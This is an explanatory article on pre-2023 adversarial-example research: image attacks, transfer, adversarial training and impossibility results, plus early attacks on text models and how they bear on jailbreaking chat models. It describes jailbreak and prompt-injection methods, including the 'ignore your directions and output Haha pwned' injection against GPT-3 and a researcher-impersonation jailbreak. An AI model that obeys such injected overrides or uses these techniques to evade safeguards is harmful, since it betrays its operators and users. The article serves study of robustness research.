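# What image-robustness researchers expected about attacks on language models before 2023

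## What is an adversarial example, and who studied them before chat models?

An adversarial example is an input an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers have studied such inputs since about 2004, first in spam filters and from 2013 mostly in neural networks that recognise images. When chatbots built on language models reached the public at the end of 2022, many of the people who knew most about making machine-learning models fail had spent the previous decade working on images. Some of them had also made claims about language, or claims that had implications for it.

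Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* starts with a photograph of a cat that Google's image classifier Inception v3 correctly labels a tabby. The classifier receives the picture as 268,203 numbers (299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values each) and returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels. Athalye arbitrarily picks the label "guacamole" and runs a short program that adjusts the numbers to raise that label's probability, changing none of them by more than two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. After 100 rounds, a person still sees the same cat, but the classifier gives guacamole a probability of about 99%.

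*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for images with changes too small to notice that cause a model to make a mistake. Its meaning has since widened. In the 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow, the co-author who coined the term, prefers to apply it to any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Under that definition, the change need not be small, and there need not be an original image. Goodfellow counts a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse a vision model.

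### The standard game

Most of the research nevertheless used the narrow sense, because it gives a contest that anyone can score. The attacker receives an image x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the list of pixel values, y is the correct label, and d is the list of amounts added to the pixels. L is the loss, which measures the model's error. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y, so it rises as that probability falls. ‖d‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L0 "norm" is the number of values changed. An attack under any of these limits is called an Lp attack.

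If ε is small enough, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after d is added, so researchers can score thousands of attacked images without paying anyone to look at them. Goodfellow gives this as the reason for the limit and calls the result a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but far from real security. Other researchers made the same criticism much more forcefully.

Attackers solve the problem with the same mathematics that trains the network. During training, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly. The training program then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. The attack, called projected gradient descent, starts at x, moves each pixel a little in the direction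 that helps, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats. Athalye's version targets a chosen wrong label, so it lowers the loss for "guacamole", whereas the formula above would raise the loss for "tabby". The "guacamole" loss was 4.19 after 10 steps (a probability of roughly 1.5%), 0.58 after 20 (roughly 56%) and 0.009 after 100 (roughly 99%).

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, explain that such tiny changes can be enough because many models, including neural networks, respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way. If the loss is close to linear around x, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss raises it by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With a quarter of a million terms in that sum, the increase can be large even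 when ε is tiny. The attacker also doesn't need the best possible d, since any d that causes the model to make an error will do.

Random changes almost never line up in this way. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Far smaller changes from an attack built for that classifier made it get all of them wrong.

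### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, although Goodfellow complains that authors often use the term for attacks that allow more access than that.

Black-box attacks work largely because an adversarial example built against one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. Of the images designed to defeat one small network, a second network of a different size misclassified 20%, but it made no errors on images with stronger random noise. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting examples to the real target. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues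 improved the method by querying the target first and training the substitute to copy its answers, and researchers used such attacks against commercial services from Google and Amazon. Attacking several substitutes at once helps further. In an experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, images built to fool four networks together reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which the attacker had not used, to 6% at most.

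Whether the attacker or the defender moves first matters as much as the attacker's access. Athalye found that rotating the doctored cat picture by 22.5 degrees restored a correct classification. Athalye then overcame this defence by letting the program change each value by up to eight steps and optimising over random rotations. The new picture was still classified as guacamole at angles up to 45 degrees either way. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Goodfellow judged that a defender who has already seen the attack usually wins by training on it, and that the unsolved problem is how to defend when the defender must commit first.

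### Adversarial training

The most durable answer to that problem was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

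The new symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the worst version of each image. In practice, a program runs projected gradient descent on a batch of images, updates the weights on the results, and repeats. The formula is appealing because a small inner maximum means that no attack within the limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has tried.

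Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that gradient descent gets close enough. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Their best model for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran, and their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

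That was optimistic, because the digit model resisted only the kind of change it had trained on. Other researchers broke it with changes that were small under a different measure of distance. Most rival defences fared worse under adaptive attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small bounded changes as largely unsolved.

### The researchers

The oldest part of this community came from computer security. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field's first work to 2004, not to the neural-network results of 2013 and 2014, as is commonly believed. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. Spammers were already doing this by hand, misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones. Biggio's group also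 published gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013, slightly before Szegedy's paper. The two lines of work had little contact, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

Research on image robustness grew out of Szegedy's paper, whose authors included Goodfellow, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever. Goodfellow later developed fast attacks and early adversarial training. Papernot worked on black-box attacks, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner became known for stronger attacks that defeated published defences. Aleksander Mądry's group contributed the min-max formula, while Zico Kolter and Eric Wong looked for mathematical proofs that no attack within the limit could succeed. Florian Tramèr worked on adaptive attacks. Justin Gilmer, at Google, became one of the sharpest critics of the standard game. Dan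 Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, both at Berkeley, treated robustness as one part of a wider safety problem and wrote the agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Carlini and OpenAI's John Schulman.

Many of these researchers later moved to language models. Carlini, Tramèr and Ludwig Schmidt, one of Mądry's co-authors, co-wrote an early study of attacks on chat models, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). Kolter and Carlini co-wrote another that year, and Steinhardt co-wrote an analysis of why such attacks work. Wagner turned to defences against prompt injection. Zaremba and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and Zaremba and Schulman both appear in the acknowledgments of the post that launched ChatGPT. The community's earlier statements are worth checking because often the same people later ran the tests.

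### From misclassified images to jailbreaks

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. Developers align a model by training it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, typically by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Carlini and colleagues describe an early jailbreak against ChatGPT, in which users posed as researchers and asked for examples of what a language model should not say.

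Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the model's directions and output "Haha pwned!!", which GPT-3 did.

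A jailbreak is a looser thing than a misclassified image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where G is the attacker's goal, LLM(P) is the model's response, and JUDGE is some procedure that decides whether the response meets the goal. There is no x, no d and no ε in this formula. Rando and colleagues explain why. Whether a label is wrong depends on the picture: an attacker who swaps a cat for a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing, so the rules must tie the attacker to the original. Developers want a chat model never to produce harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so there is no starting input to stay close to.

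There is also no single correct label. A model can refuse or comply in many different wordings, and some replies that are not refusals contain nothing harmful. Early evaluations searched responses for set phrases, and later ones mostly ask a second language model to judge. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to say whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

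A jailbreak is an adversarial example by Goodfellow's broad definition, but it does not fit the Lp game. A prediction that language models would have adversarial examples can therefore be right in the broad sense without showing much about small perturbations.

### Which statements count as expectations

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). That date is the cut-off here because anyone could then try to trick an aligned chat model, so a researcher who said it was possible was describing events rather than predicting them. OpenAI's launch post (2022) conceded that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". The cut-off is imperfect, since Willison's post had reported working attacks on GPT-3 eleven weeks earlier. Still, it excludes some later statements that could be mistaken for forecasts. For example, Carlini and colleagues wrote in June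 2023 that an adversarial example almost always exists for any trained network and any chosen behaviour.

Statements from before the cut-off also differ in how much they claim. An explicit forecast says what will or could happen to language models or to a broader class that includes them. The nearest example is in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large models that developers adapt to many uses. It warned that adversarial examples against such a model could transfer more easily to the applications built on it. The wording is cautious, but later attacks can still support or contradict it.

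General claims about adversarial examples are far more common than predictions about language models. Szegedy and colleagues called adversarial examples "somewhat universal", but their evidence came entirely from image networks. Mądry and colleagues mentioned findings that attacks might be an inherent weakness of deep learning. These claims would extend to language models, which are also deep networks, if the weakness comes from deep learning rather than from images. Neither group made that prediction in those sentences.

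Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness among four problems "ready for research" and cited the arrival of large-scale models as a reason for urgency. This shows what they thought was worth working on in 2021, but a research priority is not a forecast. The advice would have been equally sensible whether chat models turned out to be easy to break or merely important to check.

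## Did researchers think every learned system could be fooled?

By 2016, several leading researchers had said in print that attackers could fool every kind of classifier they had tested. Researchers had not settled whether this would always be true. Some thought better training would fix the problem, while others proved that no training could under certain assumptions. Very few of them mentioned language models.

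The claim that every learned system could be fooled started with Szegedy and colleagues, who found that they could fool every network they studied on every image they tried, using changes that were almost impossible to see. The networks ranged from small digit classifiers to one with about a billion weights, trained without labels on images from YouTube. To check whether the weakness came from one set of training images, they split 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. Images built to fool a network trained on the first half fooled a similar network trained on the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 of the brightness range to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

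"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) did not have a good explanation for why adversarial examples exist. It suggested that they might be like the rational numbers, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the much simpler explanation described earlier, that models respond almost linearly and so many tiny changes add up. A purely linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves all n inputs by ε and the weights have an average size of m, ignoring their signs, the score shifts by up to

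ε × n × m

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, that shift is enough to lower the probability the model gives the right answer from 95% to 5%. Random one-step changes would typically shift the score by only ε × √n × m, or about 0.015, if the weights are of roughly equal size.

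Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers had made neural networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. Their examples included LSTMs, which were then common in language work. They wrote, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." That claim would apply to almost any large network trained by gradient descent, although all their experiments used images.

Their main evidence was an attack that takes one step, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. If networks were highly irregular, so crude a method ought to fail. It usually worked:

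| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (softmax) | Digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Neural network (maxout) | Digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | Digits | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | Digits | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
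| Radial basis function network | Digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range, so the changes to the digits were not tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues justified changes of this size by saying that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

The radial basis function network in the last row of the table was the exception that mattered to Goodfellow and colleagues. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The attack fooled it more than half the time, but the network's confidence in those wrong answers averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" in that limited sense. But the networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that might have resisted attack could not fit their training data. They thought resistance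 was possible in principle but conflicted with ease of training, and that better optimisation methods might one day remove the conflict.

Goodfellow was fairly hopeful the following year. The article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, written to correct popular misconceptions, reports successful attacks on "every model we have tested", including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training example. It also calls deep learning with adversarial training the most resistant technique so far. Standard remedies, such as averaging several models and adding noise, had failed. But Goodfellow thought correct classification must be achievable, because people are not confused by the same images. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, from 2018, is less certain. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders have the lasting advantage, and warns that fixing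 models' excessive linearity might just expose another weakness that is equally hard to fix.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" and offered an alternative. Later evidence weakened the linear explanation. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where those pieces begin and end along a line through an image. If the explanation were right, an image and its attacked version should lie on the same piece. In practice, many pieces lay between them, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The one-step attack still works, so near-linearity remains a useful rule of thumb for attackers, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that all easily trained models must be fragile.

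### Transfer between different kinds of model

Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer between models. If different models learn similar weights from similar data, the same change should hurt them all. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested how widely attacks transfer. They trained five kinds of classifier on handwritten digits: a deep neural network, nearest neighbour, logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes) and a decision tree (which applies a series of threshold tests). They then built attack images against each classifier and tested them on all five. The table shows the percentage of these images that each target got wrong.

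| Attack built against | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38 | 23 | 64 | 79 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 92 | 91 | 87 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 37 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 12 | 9 | 89 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12 | 43 | 82 | 83 | 42 |

Adversarial images often transferred between models, but the rates varied widely. Decision trees misclassified most of the images, whichever model the attacker had built them against. (The text of the 2016 paper gives their lowest rate as 47%, but the published matrix has nothing below 79%.) The deep network was the hardest to fool. It misclassified at most 12% of images built against other kinds of model and, at this size of change, only 38% of those built directly against it. An ensemble in which all five models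 voted was still fooled by 44% of the images built against logistic regression.

Language models are deep networks, so the more relevant result for them is transfer between neural networks. Papernot and colleagues trained five networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits. They allowed slightly larger changes to the images and found that each network misclassified at least 49% of the images altered to fool any of the others.

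Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose design they did not know. They uploaded the digits to machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, let each service train a model, and queried that model 800 times to train a substitute. Images built against the substitute fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. After attack images were added to the Google model's training data, a fresh attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time. They concluded that existing machine-learning approaches were in general vulnerable to such attacks "regardless of their structure".

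That was the broadest universality claim of the period, and it went beyond the evidence. Every classifier in the study sorted the same ten digits. Amazon's model was logistic regression, one of the easier targets, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues showed in 2017 that images meant to cause any error transfer easily between large image models, but images meant to produce one chosen wrong label rarely produce that label in another model. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that transfer does not always occur and that nobody understood its causes well.

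### Could anyone prove that the weakness was unavoidable?

Experiments can only test models that exist, but in 2018 two groups used the geometry of spaces with many dimensions to try to prove something about all possible classifiers.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task simple enough to analyse. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to classify each point by its sphere. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million. Yet an attack that moved along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

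They then proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Dividing by √500, which is 22.4, gives 0.10.

In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator. If the sphere has radius 1, any single coordinate of a random point has a typical size of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in one cap around a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.10, just above the equator, so most points are still close to an error.

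Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, to 0.21. But when Gilmer and colleagues gave unlimited data to a simpler network suited to the task, it learned a perfect boundary and so had no adversarial examples.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow a model about five times as robust. Even if similar limits held for other data, they wrote, defence would still be possible but would require better generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also describes the sphere result as a warning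 about geometry, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with a more realistic space, the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They proved that, for any classifier and any class that fills at most half the cube, a random image from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε, with probability at least

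1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of a uniform distribution over the cube. If U is a million, ε = 2 is enough to make the probability greater than 99.999%. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

The guarantee then depends on U, which can be extremely large. Suppose a class used only half the range of each of the 150,528 pixel values and was spread evenly within that region. U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, which is a third of the diagonal and too large to count as a small change. Real images are concentrated in much more complicated ways, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that the true distribution of images is unknown.

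Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues also suggested that the number of dimensions was not the main problem. Enlarging a digit by repeating its pixels adds dimensions but makes it no harder to defend in principle, provided the permitted change grows in proportion. The small photographs in CIFAR-10 have about as many dimensions as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but classifiers for them were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of the photographs. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. Theorists have continued this work. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, studies networks with random weights.

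### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data. Images contain patterns, which they called non-robust features, that predict the label but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features, so an attacker can change the model's prediction without changing what a person sees.

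In their most striking experiment, they altered pictures so that an existing classifier put them in a different class, relabelled each picture with that class, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly all the training pictures would have looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. It could only have learned this from patterns that people cannot see. In the reverse experiment, they built a dataset that kept only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model.

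This explains why attacks transfer between models, since those trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns whatever their design. It also implies that the weakness is less inevitable than the geometric theorems suggest, because a model could ignore non-robust features, though it would lose some useful information.

Later work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with models trained on labelled images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some attacks use non-robust features but argues that others exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, which it calls adversarial bugs.

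### An impossibility claim about large models

The most direct argument before ChatGPT that large models could not be made secure came from a different line of research. *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which appeared two months before ChatGPT's release, argued that large models could not be both highly accurate and secure. High accuracy seemed to require enormous models and more data than anyone could obtain except from ordinary users. Such data vary widely from person to person, and existing theory suggested that this made high accuracy incompatible with both security and privacy.

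The later version, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, estimates that a billion people writing 300 words a day would produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade, about a hundred times as many as all books contain. Nobody can verify that much text. Some of it is private, and some comes from fake accounts whose owners want to influence the model, a practice known as data poisoning. Honest people also disagree about how to finish a sentence such as "vaccines are", so it is hard to tell a poisoner from a sincere contributor.

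Training amounts to repeatedly averaging adjustments computed from different people's data. Statisticians have proved limits on how accurately anyone can compute an average while tolerating dishonest contributors or hiding what each person contributed. The achievable accuracy falls as each contribution contains more numbers and as the contributors differ more. In the simplest case, an estimate from one person's m data points differs from that person's true average by about σ√(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and σ is the spread in each. For a person with a million data points and a model with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, the error is about 418σ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that secure training is very unlikely to be easier than secure averaging. This is plausible, but it is not a theorem about language models.

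This argument is about attackers who plant training data or extract private information, and it hardly covers people who type hostile prompts into a finished model. A model trained only on honest, public text could still have jailbreaks, and preventing jailbreaks would not necessarily stop a model from leaking what it had memorised.

The 2022 abstract is about foundation models in general, while the 2023 text names language models in its first sentence, discusses GPT-4 and calls for a moratorium on rushed deployment. The 2023 text also says that hard-coded rules, fine-tuning and instructions placed ahead of the user's text are far from guaranteeing security. Developers use these methods to make chat models refuse requests, so this passage comes closest to discussing jailbreaks. But it was written after ChatGPT's release, so it can't count as a forecast.

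### Which assumptions hold for a chat model?

The linear argument requires inputs that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, all at once. Tokens don't allow this, because an attacker can only replace one token with another. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with full access can compute gradients for those numbers, but the attacker still has to submit real tokens. Researchers attacking text classifiers had already met this difficulty. It matters less for a chat model than it might seem, because users aren't limited to small changes.

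The geometric theorems carry over less well to text. Shafahi and colleagues proved one version that counts how many values the attacker changes, which is closest to swapping words. It gives a probability of at least 1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n) that changing k of n values is enough. With U = 1, changing 1,000 of an image's 150,528 values, less than 1%, nearly always works. If the same formula applied to a 100-token prompt, the attacker would need to change about 26 tokens for an equally strong guarantee. U = 1 would also mean that every sequence of tokens was equally likely, but almost all random sequences are gibberish.

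On the other hand, a jailbreaker needs only one prompt that produces harmful instructions, however strange it looks, whereas these theorems show that almost every input has an error close to it. Any model that sometimes complies when it should refuse has such prompts. The attacker still has to find one, and Shafahi and colleagues allowed that the search might be too hard in practice.

Training a chat model to refuse also gives it a safe response that an image classifier lacks. Shafahi and colleagues considered letting a classifier answer "don't know", and Goodfellow considered letting it reject suspicious inputs. Both pointed out that the attacker would still gain something, since a spammer benefits whenever a filter declines to classify a message. A jailbreaker gains nothing from a refusal, although a model that refused too freely would be useless to everyone else.

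The assumptions behind transfer fit language models fairly well, because developers train these models on overlapping collections of web text and teach them to refuse similar requests. Liu's result about chosen labels is a reason for doubt, since a jailbreaker also wants a particular kind of output. But many wordings would satisfy a jailbreaker, while only one label counted in Liu's test. The explanation from Ilyas and colleagues probably extends to language models most easily, because text must also contain patterns that help predict the next word and that no reader notices, though their evidence came from images.

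Most of these researchers did not explicitly extend their claims to language models. Szegedy, Papernot, Gilmer, Shafahi, Ilyas and their colleagues wrote about classifiers, nearly always for images. Goodfellow and colleagues came a little closer in 2014 when they named LSTMs. In 2018 Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot said the principles applied to much more general kinds of AI, but their example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, explicitly included language models and named GPT first, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues extended the claim to foundation models generally. The Stanford report of 2021 was more cautious than either, but its warning concerned hostile inputs to a finished model, which is how people later attacked ChatGPT.

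## What had attacks on text models shown by 2022?

By 2022, researchers had used optimised attacks to break film-review classifiers, question-answering systems, commercial translation services and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some came from image research. Papernot co-wrote the earliest and latest of the main experiments, and Goodfellow helped bring adversarial training to text. The experiments showed that learned text models could be fooled, as image models could. It remained unclear whether text was harder to attack than images, and none of the experiments involved a model trained to refuse requests.

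### Swapping words and adding sentences

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time while keeping a memory of what it has read. They had trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative. It had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and represented each as a vector of 128 numbers.

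Following the gradient would almost never lead to the vector of a real word, so Papernot and colleagues replaced a word in the review with the dictionary word that lay closest to the right direction. They repeated this until the label changed. The attack worked on all of the roughly 2,000 training reviews and changed an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words.

A reader would often notice that one word in eight had changed. In one example, the program replaced the first word of a complaint with a word of praise, which left the sentence ungrammatical. Papernot and colleagues left the problem of preserving grammar and meaning to future work. The classifier also labelled only 78.21% of unseen reviews correctly.

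Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence after the original text and left the text itself unchanged. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that adding one misleading sentence to a passage could make systems answer questions about it wrongly. A program wrote each sentence by changing key words in the question and combining the result with an invented answer of the right type. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that answered the real question. For example, one question asked which quarterback was 38 years old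 in a particular Super Bowl. The added sentence gave the shirt number of an invented quarterback in an invented championship, and a leading system named the invented player. Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

People did much better, though their score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that fall came from ordinary slips, because the attack used the worst result from up to five versions of each question. With a single random sentence, people scored 89.2.

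Jia and Liang tested four of the systems in more detail:

| Text added to the paragraph | What the attacker needs from the system | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75.7 |
| One approved sentence, chosen at random | Nothing | about 43 |
| The most damaging of several approved sentences | Its answers | 31.3 |
| Ten common words in any order | Its probabilities | 46.1 |
| Ten words in any order, including words from the question | Its probabilities | 6.7 |

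The most damaging additions were gibberish. The attacker's program started with random words and kept replacing them with whichever ones lowered the score most.

Jia and Liang argued that the grammatical attacks exposed the opposite weakness from the one in image models. An image classifier is oversensitive, because it changes its answer when nothing meaningful has changed. The reading systems were "overstable", because they did not detect that a few different words had changed a sentence's meaning. This supports the broad expectation that attackers could fool text models, but not the idea that text models would fail for the same reason as image models. Goodfellow's linear explanation, for example, is about oversensitivity.

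How well an attack transferred between systems also depended on the kind of attack. Grammatical sentences built against one system worked well on the others, but gibberish that cut one system's score to 4.8 left the other three with scores between 46.4 and 60.5.

Training on attacked paragraphs seemed to help at first, raising one system's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers. The score fell to 39.2, probably because the system had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. Many defences for image models had also failed once attackers adapted to them.

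### How HotFlip ranks swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, gave text attackers an efficient way to use gradients. Suppose an attacker is considering replacing token a with token b. Let e_a and e_b be the two tokens' vectors, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. The estimated increase in the loss is

(e_b − e_a) · g

The dot means that the attacker multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In a toy model whose vectors have two numbers, let g = (2, −1) and e_a = (0, 1), with two possible replacements:

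- For (1, 0), the difference from e_a is (1, −1), so the score is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3.
- For (0.5, 2), the difference is (0.5, 1), so the score is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The attacker would try (1, 0) first. For the other replacement, the first number adds 1 to the estimate and the second subtracts 1, so the estimated change in the loss is zero.

A text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about a million single-token swaps, and testing them all would take about that many runs of the model. HotFlip instead runs the model once forwards and once backwards to get the gradients, then uses them to rank every swap with simple arithmetic.

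The ranking is an estimate because it assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two tokens. This assumption works well for tiny changes to pixels, but it can be less accurate for a token swap, which is a much larger change. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several promising sets of changes, runs the model on them and adds further changes to the best.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method for models that process text letter by letter. (Their formula subtracts one gradient entry from another, which gives the same score.) They attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Changing the last letter of "mood" in a sentence about Soweto's centenary switched the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

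By changing at most 10% of an article's characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. When mistakes needed only 50% confidence to count, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, which Ebrahimi and colleagues still considered unacceptable.

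Attacks that swapped whole words were much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning of film reviews by swapping only words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and by leaving common words such as "the" alone. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 successful attacks, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Triggers that work on any text

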